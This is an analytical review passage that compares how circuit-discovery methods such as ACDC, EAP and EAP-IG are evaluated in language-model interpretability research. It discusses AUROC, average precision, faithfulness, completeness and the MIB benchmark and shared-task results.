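In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and head importance scoring on the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. They ran ACDC and Subnetwork Probing at many settings, from strict to lenient. For head importance scoring, they took the top-ranked heads at every cutoff. They then calculated each method's AUROC over edges.

The methods were set to preserve either the model's full set of predictions, measured by KL divergence, or a task measure, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The tests were then repeated with zeros in place of corrupted activity.

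| Task | Set-up | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Corrupted activity, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Corrupted activity, task measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| | Zeros, KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | Corrupted activity, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | Corrupted activity, task measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
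| | Zeros, KL divergence | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | Corrupted activity, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | Corrupted activity, task measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| | Zeros, KL divergence | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

With corrupted activity and KL divergence, ACDC had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, and Conmy and colleagues judged it the best method overall. But its lead depended on the set-up. On the indirect-object task, switching from KL divergence to the task measure cut ACDC's AUROC by 0.28 and put head importance scoring first. On Greater-Than, the same switch lowered ACDC's AUROC to below 0.5 and put Subnetwork Probing first.

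Zero ablation lowered Subnetwork Probing's scores the most, from 0.806 to 0.163 on Greater-Than. Such a low score doesn't necessarily mean the method was more likely to select wrong edges than right ones, because the pessimistic steps between runs can push a score well below 0.5. The researchers who found these circuits hadn't used zero ablation.

ACDC's best scores on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks imply very different lists of edges, although the scores look similar. An AUROC of 0.853 means the average true edge ranks below 14.7% of the false ones. The next table converts each score into the number of false edges ranked above the average true edge. The last column gives the precision at a cut-off that includes that many false edges, assuming it also includes every true edge.

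| Task | True edges / all edges | Base rate | ACDC's AUROC | False edges above the average true edge | Highest possible precision at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 / 1,377 | 2.7% | 0.982 | 24 | 61% |
| Indirect object | 1,041 / 32,923 | 3.2% | 0.869 | 4,180 | 20% |
| Greater-Than | 262 / 32,923 | 0.8% | 0.853 | 4,800 | 5% |

The real numbers of false edges are probably somewhat lower, because pessimistic steps understate the area. Even so, only the Docstring score is compatible with a list in which most of the edges ranked above a typical true edge are also true.

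An average also hides how much a method's precision varies along the list. In the Greater-Than run described earlier, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of them correct. If that run belongs to the same curve, the first 68 true edges have no false edges above them, and the other 194 have an average of about 6,500 false edges above them. At that depth, precision is below 4%. ACDC therefore found a quarter of the circuit without error but was nearly useless for finding the rest, which an AUROC of 0.853 does not show.

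Some of the parts ACDC missed were predictable. Ablating an edge of a Negative Name Mover Head widens the gap between the right and wrong names. When ACDC is set to preserve a large gap, this change counts as an improvement. It therefore falls below any positive threshold, and ACDC removes the edge. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered the negative heads with this measure.

KL divergence should do better, because it rises whenever predictions move away from the original ones in either direction. But even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. A larger threshold would produce a small, mostly correct circuit with one whole class of heads missing.

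The two compiled networks gave much lower scores. With corrupted activity, ACDC had an AUROC of 0.679 on the network that calculates the share of "x" characters and 0.200 on the one that reverses a list. The ablation mismatch that Miller and colleagues identified explains such failures. These circuits have only 10 and 15 true edges, so the AUROC of a random ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 to 0.09, and 0.679 would be only about two standard deviations above chance.

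EAP did better than ACDC on average in the tests by Syed and colleagues. However, the tests covered only three circuits, which researchers had found by hand and whose accuracy was uncertain, so they couldn't show which method was better in general.

### Sixteen networks with built-in circuits

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, the original Subnetwork Probing, which masks nodes, and a version of it that masks edges. The training had not fixed which of a head's inputs the network uses, so they counted a head as selected if a method selected its query, key or value.

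Each effect size below is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a random network is higher than another method's on a random network, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat the node version of Subnetwork Probing, although the two had looked similar on the manual circuits. It beat EAP by even more, probably because these networks have very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is as good. Sixteen networks are too few to support that conclusion, since a test on so few could easily miss a modest difference.

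Gupta and colleagues say they used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but they probably used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For an effect size of 0.54 with 16 networks per method, the Mann–Whitney test would give a p-value of about 0.7, but they report 0.03. The smallest p-value in their full set of comparisons, 0.000031, equals 2/2¹⁶, which is the lowest value the Wilcoxon test can give for 16 pairs. A paired test is also the better choice because every method worked on the same networks.

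On this reading, ACDC had a small but fairly consistent advantage over the edge version of Subnetwork Probing. That advantage is still doubtful, because there are ten pairwise comparisons among five methods, and a p-value of 0.03 would not remain significant after a standard correction for them. ACDC's advantages over EAP and over the node version of Subnetwork Probing would remain significant.

Every method except EAP beat ACDC on a network that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the compiled versions of their networks. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled version as on the trained one in all but five cases, so results on compiled networks probably overstate how well a method would do on trained ones.

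### One network in the *MIB* benchmark

Mueller and colleagues included one network with a known circuit in their 2025 benchmark, *MIB*. The network has six layers with four heads each, and they trained it to perform the indirect-object task using the simplified circuit from InterpBench. Because the circuit is known, they could have calculated precision and recall, but they reported AUROC for this network.

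| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging gradients over activations in each layer | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with learned constants as replacements | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask over edges | 0.74 |
| EAP with corrupted activity | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging gradients over inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, which compare a sender's output with a receiver's input | 0.71 |
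| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

The input version of EAP-IG had the best overall results on the benchmark's other tasks, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but five other methods did better at recovering known circuits. Exact patching, which measures the effect of ablating each edge instead of estimating it, did worse than scoring edges at random.

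Random scores should have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, so the 0.44 needs an explanation. The obvious candidate is chance. If each layer has an MLP block and each head has three separate inputs, the network has 1,108 edges. Mueller and colleagues do not say how many are true, but the formula for random rankings shows how much this matters:

| True edges (assumed) | Standard deviation, one random ranking | Standard deviation, mean of three |
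|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With 20 true edges, an AUROC of 0.44 would be unremarkable for one random ranking and slightly unlikely for an average of three. Mueller and colleagues averaged three random seeds for their other scores, but they don't say they did so for AUROC. With 100 true edges, 0.44 would be about two standard deviations below 0.5 for one ranking and more than three for an average of three. There could be 100 true edges, because Gupta and colleagues mapped each node of the simplified circuit to an entire layer of their network, and Mueller and colleagues followed their method closely.

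The small number of circuit sizes is a less likely explanation. According to Tan and colleagues, the benchmark calculates AUROC from ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. For random scores, this leaves the expected area at exactly 0.5 and slightly reduces its spread. Joining the points with pessimistic steps would give about 0.32 on average, but the benchmark doesn't do this.

Chance is a weaker explanation for exact patching's score of 0.28. With 20 true edges, that would be more than three standard deviations below 0.5, although edges that share a head tend to score high or low together, which makes extreme results more likely. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also note that it tests each edge alone, so it may miss how edges work together. Fewer examples would add noise, but noise should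 pull a score towards 0.5 rather than below it.

The ranking may also have been partly reversed. For some of its scores the benchmark ranks edges by the size of their effect, and for others by the signed effect, which puts edges with negative effects at the bottom. If the AUROC calculation used signed effects and many true edges had negative ones, a good method could score well below 0.5. Reversing the rankings would turn exact patching's 0.28 into 0.72 and node attribution patching's 0.30 into 0.70, both close to the other methods' scores. This is only a guess, but exact patching is the most direct measurement of an edge's effect, so its low score is a reason to check the ranking before concluding that the method is poor.

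Even the best score in the table is little help in judging whether the method's selections are usable. With an AUROC of 0.81, about 200 false edges rank above the average true edge. Selecting every edge down to that rank would give a precision of at most 9% if the circuit has 20 edges and 34% if it has 100.

### AUROC and average precision on the same circuits

Tan and colleagues published the most direct comparison of AUROC with other scores. They started with 84 InterpBench networks and added eight they had trained in the same way. They set aside 48 of the original 84 because each had the same circuit as one of eight networks they kept. An average over all of InterpBench would therefore count a few circuits many times. After further exclusions, they used 25 networks to train or tune the methods and 16 to test them. No two of the 16 test networks are closely related in program or circuit,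 unlike some of the 25.

The test networks are small, with graphs of 110 to 1,520 edges and a median of 262. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, so true edges are about seven times as common as in the Greater-Than task.

Tan and colleagues added two methods of their own to the five that Gupta and colleagues had tested. Graph Circuit Learning trains a neural network on known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of unfamiliar networks. The trained network passes information between connected edges, so one edge's score can depend on others. The second method adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining neural networks that work on graphs. It scores edges from the model's weights and is trained to keep the model's output the same when low-scoring edges carry corrupted activity. This training does not require known circuits.

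In the main evaluation, which used *MIB*'s ten circuit sizes, Graph Circuit Learning had a median AUROC of 0.946 and PGExplainer had 0.950. EAP-IG scored slightly higher than both, and ACDC and EAP slightly lower. The gap between the two new methods is too small to matter, since the median for Graph Circuit Learning had a standard deviation of 0.014 across repeated training runs.

When Tan and colleagues used every available threshold, ACDC now had the highest median, at 0.979, followed by EAP-IG at 0.975, EAP at 0.960 and Graph Circuit Learning at 0.945. PGExplainer fell to 0.887.

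Ten sizes give a crude picture of such small graphs. In a graph of 262 edges, the two smallest sizes allow no edges and the third allows only one. Between a fifth of the graph and the whole graph, there is only one measured point, and straight lines fill in the rest. ACDC is at a further disadvantage because it produces whole circuits instead of a ranking, and those circuits may all be far from the size limit. At the 2% limit, its median recall was 10%, compared with 50% for EAP-IG.

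The two evaluations differed in more than the number of cut-offs. With fixed sizes, Tan and colleagues could build a circuit greedily from the output backwards, whereas a plain threshold uses only the scores. Tuning also led to a different version of Graph Circuit Learning in each evaluation. For ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, "every threshold" meant at most 16 settings. Tan and colleagues treat the ten-size results as primary because they compare all methods at the same sizes. The full set of thresholds seems better for judging how well a method ranks edges, at least if the method scores every edge.

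Methods differ much more in average precision than in AUROC. In the table below, AUROC uses every threshold, while the last two columns use only circuits with no more edges than the reference. The percentages are medians over the 16 networks.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 58% | 58% |
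| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.914 | 0.489 | 53% | 46% |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 60% | 59% |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.553 | 50% | 49% |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.509 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.819 | 0.352 | 50% | 36% |

All these methods did far better than chance. A random ranking of 262 edges, 15 of them true, would have an average precision of about 0.08. But methods with an AUROC around 0.95 still missed more than 40% of the circuit, and 29% to 42% of the edges they selected were wrong.

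When the base rate of true edges is low, a method can have a high AUROC and still rank many false edges above true ones. In a graph with 15 true edges and 247 false ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that about 12 false edges rank above a true edge on average. That is a small share of the false edges, but almost as many as the circuit has true edges. On Greater-Than, the same AUROC would mean that about 1,630 false edges rank above a true edge on average.

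The order of the methods also depends on the score. PGExplainer has a lower mean AUROC than EAP and Graph Circuit Learning but a higher average precision than either. Someone who wanted a short list of edges to study might therefore choose PGExplainer over EAP, but EAP had better precision and recall when the list was the same size as the reference circuit. Average precision covers the whole ranking of edges, so it can disagree with the result at any one cut-off. The position of Graph Circuit Learning is less certain because its AUROC comes from a different version of the method than its other scores.

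AUROC can fall only slightly when precision and recall fall a lot. In a control experiment, Tan and colleagues removed the connections through which Graph Circuit Learning passes information, so that it had to score each edge alone. Its median AUROC, computed from ten circuit sizes, fell only from 0.946 to 0.926. At the size of the reference circuit, however, precision fell from 53% to 38% and recall from 46% to 30%, while mean average precision fell from 0.489 to 0.379. The connections therefore matter much more to someone who plans to use the selected circuit than the small change in AUROC suggests.

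Larger selections recover more of the circuit but contain more errors. The table shows the median precision and recall of EAP-IG at several size limits.

| Size limit, share of all edges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 48% | 93% |
| 10% | 29% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |

In a typical test network, the top tenth of EAP-IG's ranking contained the whole circuit, but about seven in ten of the edges there were not part of it. The ranking would work well for ruling out the other 90% of the network, but less well for reading the circuit directly from the selected edges.

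EAP did much better here than in the earlier InterpBench comparison, where ACDC beat it on nearly every network. Its median AUROC of 0.960 was close to ACDC's, although its lower mean of 0.896 suggests that it did badly on a few networks. The two studies can share only some of their networks, which could explain part of the change. Tan and colleagues also used networks with known circuits to decide whether to rank each method's edges by signed or absolute scores. That may have helped EAP, but a researcher studying a new behaviour in a language model would not have this help.

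### From small networks to GPT-2 Small

The precision measured on small networks would be lower in a larger graph where true edges are rarer. ACDC's 71% precision at a base rate of 5.7% implies a false-positive rate of about 1.4%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be 57% on the indirect-object circuit and 24% on Greater-Than. EAP-IG's would be 43% and 16%. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different networks.

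ACDC's results on Greater-Than don't follow this pattern closely. The 68 edges it selected were all correct, so the top of its list was much better than the conversion suggests, but the rest was much worse. In the small networks, ACDC found 56% of the circuit at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. On Greater-Than, it needed an average false-positive rate of about 20% to reach the true edges beyond the first 68.

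The size of GPT-2 Small and errors in the reference circuit may both contribute to ACDC's poor result on the rest of the Greater-Than circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn that the manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges, which a good method would rank low and so appear to miss. The built-in circuits have fewer such errors but exist only in tiny networks. No current test combines a large trained network with a complete and reliable list of true edges, so it is unclear how much of the poor result is due to ACDC itself.

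## Scoring circuits when the true one is unknown

When no reference circuit exists, researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether what remains still behaves like the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three such tests, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three measure behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to whether the circuit contains the right edges.

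### Faithfulness as a ratio

Wang and colleagues measured performance on the indirect-object task as the average gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the correct name and the repeated name. The full model's gap was 3.56 and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Later papers usually subtract a baseline first:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

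Here m is the task measure, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every edge ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The ratio has no upper or lower limit. A circuit can score well above 1 if it leaves out components that hurt the model's performance, and it scores below 0 if it favours the wrong answer more strongly than the ablated model does.

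The baseline makes scores hard to compare between tasks. Hanna and colleagues published the two reference values for GPT-2 Small, which are enough to work out the score of a hypothetical circuit that has no preference between right and wrong answers:

| Task | Full model | Every edge corrupted | Faithfulness of a circuit with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
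| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Naming a capital's country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |

On the indirect-object task, the corrupted sentence replaces the repeated name with a third one, so the model has no basis for favoring either original name. On the gender-bias task, the model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", so the fully corrupted model strongly favors "he". A circuit with no gender bias is therefore most of the way from the corrupted model to the full model, and gets a faithfulness of 0.79. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance. On this task, a circuit could reach that target with a gap of 0.27 between "she" and "he", which is only 30% of the full model's bias.

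The task measure is also an average over prompts, so a circuit's overshoots on half the prompts can cancel its undershoots on the other half and make it look perfectly faithful. Calculating KL divergence on each prompt before averaging avoids this.

### Completeness, minimality and what they miss

Faithfulness is a poor substitute for recall. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads and a few others. By their description, the simpler circuit has 13 heads, so its recall against the 26-head circuit is 50%. Yet its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The Negative Name Mover Heads presumably account for much of the difference, because adding them lowers the score for the correct name.

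They introduced completeness to catch such omissions. A circuit is complete if it keeps matching the model when researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is performance on the task. Suppose two identical circuits feed an OR gate and C is only the first of them, which is perfectly faithful alone. If K is the whole of C, nothing remains of it, whereas the model still performs the task with the second circuit. The score is then large, and it reveals that something is missing.

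A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores for the full circuit and showed that the simpler one was incomplete. A greedy search, which built K head by head to maximize the score, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the model's original performance, and similarly bad subsets for the simpler circuit. Whether a circuit looks complete therefore depends on how hard someone searches for bad subsets, and the hardest search did not distinguish the full circuit from a version with half its heads missing.

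Minimality plays the part of precision. A circuit is minimal if each component v matters in at least some situation, meaning that there is a subset K of the other components for which the following score is high:

minimality of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The subset K is included because redundant components, such as the backup heads, may matter only once others are removed. Every component of the indirect-object circuit scored at least 1% of the model's performance. This threshold is low, and a stricter one would count some heads as unnecessary.

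Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin (Niels and Iván on the forum LessWrong) showed with toy examples that both tests can give the wrong answer. In one of them, node A performs the task perfectly by itself. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. Ablation sets a node's output to zero, so removing just one of the pair ruins the result. If A alone is the right answer, precision and recall can be set beside the two tests:

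| Circuit | Performance | Complete? | Minimal? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 33% | 100% |
| A, −1 | 0 | No | Yes | 50% | 100% |

The second circuit passes every test although two of its three nodes do nothing useful. The third fails completeness although it lacks nothing, and removing a node makes it complete. It fails because the definition of completeness includes the case where K is empty, which is the test for faithfulness. An unfaithful circuit is therefore also incomplete, even when the cause is a component that should not be there.

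The example relies on zero ablation. Replacing the two constant nodes' outputs with their outputs on another prompt would change nothing, so the second circuit would correctly fail minimality. But two nodes whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt and always cancel would recreate the problem.

Minimality also depends on how finely the circuit is divided into nodes. A circuit that is minimal when −1 and +1 are separate nodes stops being minimal when they are merged, because removing the merged node changes nothing. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin conclude that the test should remove every possible subset of components rather than one component at a time, but this would be far too slow for circuits of realistic size.

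A second toy example has a backup node. A circuit without this node is faithful but incomplete, and uit de Bos and Arcuschin think one can argue either way about whether the circuit should include it. Someone who wants to know how the model normally works might leave the backup out, while someone who plans to disable the behaviour needs to include it.

Neither test gives a percentage that can replace precision or recall. An incompleteness score of 3.09 shows that something important is missing, but the missing part could be one head or twenty. Most automated benchmarks measure only faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that *MIB* has no automated measure of completeness.

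### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges) and summarises the curve in two ways. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, then

CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

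CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, for k from 0 to 1

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, where higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that help the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

The two scores can require different circuits. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, the version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over inputs has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Those circuits would have a CMD of at least 2.2, but the method's listed CMD is 0.04. The two figures presumably come from the benchmark's two ways of ranking edges, by signed effect for CPR and by absolute effect for CMD.

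Both areas use a linear axis for circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the area, and those with less than 1% of the edges make up 1%. The reference circuits for the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks have 3.0% and 0.7% of GPT-2 Small's edges, so nearly all of the score comes from circuits much larger than the ones researchers want to find.

Joining the ten points with straight lines gives each size a fixed weight in the total. The last column shows what the weights would be on a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.1%.

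| Circuit size | Weight, linear axis | Weight, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 25% | 5% |

The 100% circuit is the full model, which has a faithfulness of 1 whatever the method, and this adds 0.25 to every method's CPR. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%, its faithfulness curve stays at 0 until that point and then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100%. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, so the method has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 even though its circuits are useless. Random circuits in *MIB* do barely better, with a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, depending on the model and task. A CPR of 0.3 therefore does not mean that a method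 recovers 30% of the behaviour.

A good CMD score gives almost no information about a method's small circuits. A method whose circuits were useless at every size up to 2% and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.03. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG have exactly that score on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, so their small circuits could be useless, although the score doesn't show that they are.

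Results at a single small size suggest that this matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness at 5% of edges for several variants of the indirect-object task in GPT-2. When EAP's circuits were tested on the variant they came from, faithfulness ranged from −0.85, with three people in the sentence, to 0.40, with letters in place of names. It was 0.07 for the standard two-person version. The prompts and perhaps the rule for selecting edges differ from *MIB*'s, so the results need not match. Still, a method that was useless up to 5% and perfect from 10% would have a CMD of only 0.07, which would look excellent compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

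A logarithmic axis would change some comparisons. Suppose method X produces perfect circuits from 1% of the edges upwards, except that its circuits at 20% and 50% overshoot the model by a tenth. Method Y produces perfect circuits only from 10% upwards. Both are useless below those sizes. On the linear axis, X has a CMD of 0.067 and Y has 0.074, so X is penalized almost as much for a slight overshoot in two large circuits as Y is for needing ten times as many edges. On the logarithmic axis, X scores 0.31 and Y scores 0.62.

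But a logarithmic axis can't start at zero, and the choice of starting point affects every weight. Starting at 0.1% gives 28% of the total weight to circuits with at most 0.5% of the edges. The Greater-Than reference circuit is larger than any of these, so every method would lose points for failing at something that may be impossible.

A size cap is simpler. Integrating only up to 5% would leave out the huge circuits, although on a linear axis 61% of the remaining area would still lie between 2% and 5%. Hanna and colleagues effectively used a cap when they aimed for at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. The smallest size that reaches a chosen faithfulness is also easy to understand, but it doesn't show how faithful circuits of other sizes are. Whichever summary a paper reports, publishing the faithfulness at all ten sizes would let readers calculate the others.

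### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP competition. Arad and colleagues scored the methods on prompts that entrants could not see. The table shows the three combinations of model and task with the most entries. The organisers supplied EAP and EAP-IG as baselines. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
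|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

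The ensembles come from *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether combining methods improves their scores. The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning, the slower mask-learning method, from EAP-IG's scores. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores and had the best or joint best CPR in all three columns.

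Besides using an exact optimiser, Nikankin and colleagues changed how they selected edges in two ways. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose effect was positive in some and negative in others. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive effects and filled the rest with the edges whose effects were largest in absolute value.

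Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD scores, but they are only slightly better than those of the input version of EAP-IG. Over the nine combinations that Nikankin and colleagues entered, their CMD was better than EAP-IG's in three, the same in three and worse in three. One of the worse results was on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.09 for plain EAP. Their CPR was better than EAP-IG's in seven of the nine.

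The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD on the indirect-object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, level with the best result. In Qwen-2.5 it was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the score. The ensembles covered only three of the eleven combinations, so nobody knows whether their lead would hold in larger models. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, every entry had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, so CMD can no longer separate the methods. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, so later entries may have beaten these 2025 results.

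### The case for faithfulness over overlap

Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a better measure than overlap with a manual circuit, even when a manual circuit exists, because overlap does not show that a circuit works. They found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

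One reason is that overlap counts all components equally. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Yet at around 250 edges, they overlapped more with the circuit found by exact patching than EAP-IG's circuits did, in both nodes and edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which barely changes recall even though little else works without that edge.

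EAP also selected many heads with no incoming edges in the circuit. Such heads receive only corrupted input, so Hanna and colleagues removed them before testing. At 100 and 200 edges, this eliminated EAP's circuits. Calculating precision and recall before this step would have credited EAP with edges that could not affect the output.

Hanna and colleagues then compared circuits for different tasks. They measured how much two circuits overlap and how faithful each is on the other's task. The two measures correlate well (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges), but much of that agreement comes from pairs that share almost everything or almost nothing. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as gems for diamonds, have a moderate node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has only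 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

This is good evidence that overlap can't replace a test of whether the circuit works, but weaker evidence against edge precision and recall as measures of recovery. The 0% result comes from a circuit that had 90% of the right nodes but may have had many wrong edges between them. For subject–verb agreement, the comparison circuit itself came from an automated method. Hanna and colleagues concede that faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness, and that overlap could measure completeness if the manual circuits were reliable, which they doubt. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance when comparing circuits, so that missing the edge to the first MLP block would lower the score more than missing a trivial one. That would require researchers to publish a score for every edge.

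### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is also the better one. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times each on 14 tasks, with different prompts each time, and cut every circuit found to the size of the reference circuit. Four tasks use pretrained language models: indirect-object, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym-letter prediction. The other ten use InterpBench networks.

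Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's predictions were to the full model's on 100 validation prompts, using KL divergence. Behaviour was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, it was the share of valid years. For the behaviour score, they always replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. For faithfulness, they also tried replacing it with averages and zeros. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the worse behaviour.

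The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. Both circuits in a pair come from the same method and the same task. The figures in brackets are the percentage points of behaviour a user would lose on average by choosing the more faithful circuit in a misranked pair.

| Method | Activity from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
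| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs, ignoring ties, so faithfulness scores based on zero ablation were hardly better than chance for three of the four methods. When ablation instead substituted activity from other prompts, as most of these methods do, faithfulness scores ranked most pairs correctly, by a wide margin.

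The losses in that first column are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is about one prompt, so some of these pairs are probably equally good and differ only by chance. The two scores will rank equally good circuits differently about half the time, also by chance. Large losses are rarer. Across all three kinds of ablation, Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks. KL divergence and two other versions of faithfulness all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of these, or 8.5%. The loss was at least five points in 144, or 0.9%.

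Ranking by faithfulness can also misorder circuits that no discovery method produced. Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits by swapping between one component and three quarters of the components in a reference circuit for others. On the language-model tasks, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs in the wrong order when ablation used activity from other prompts. Ablating with zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 26 points.

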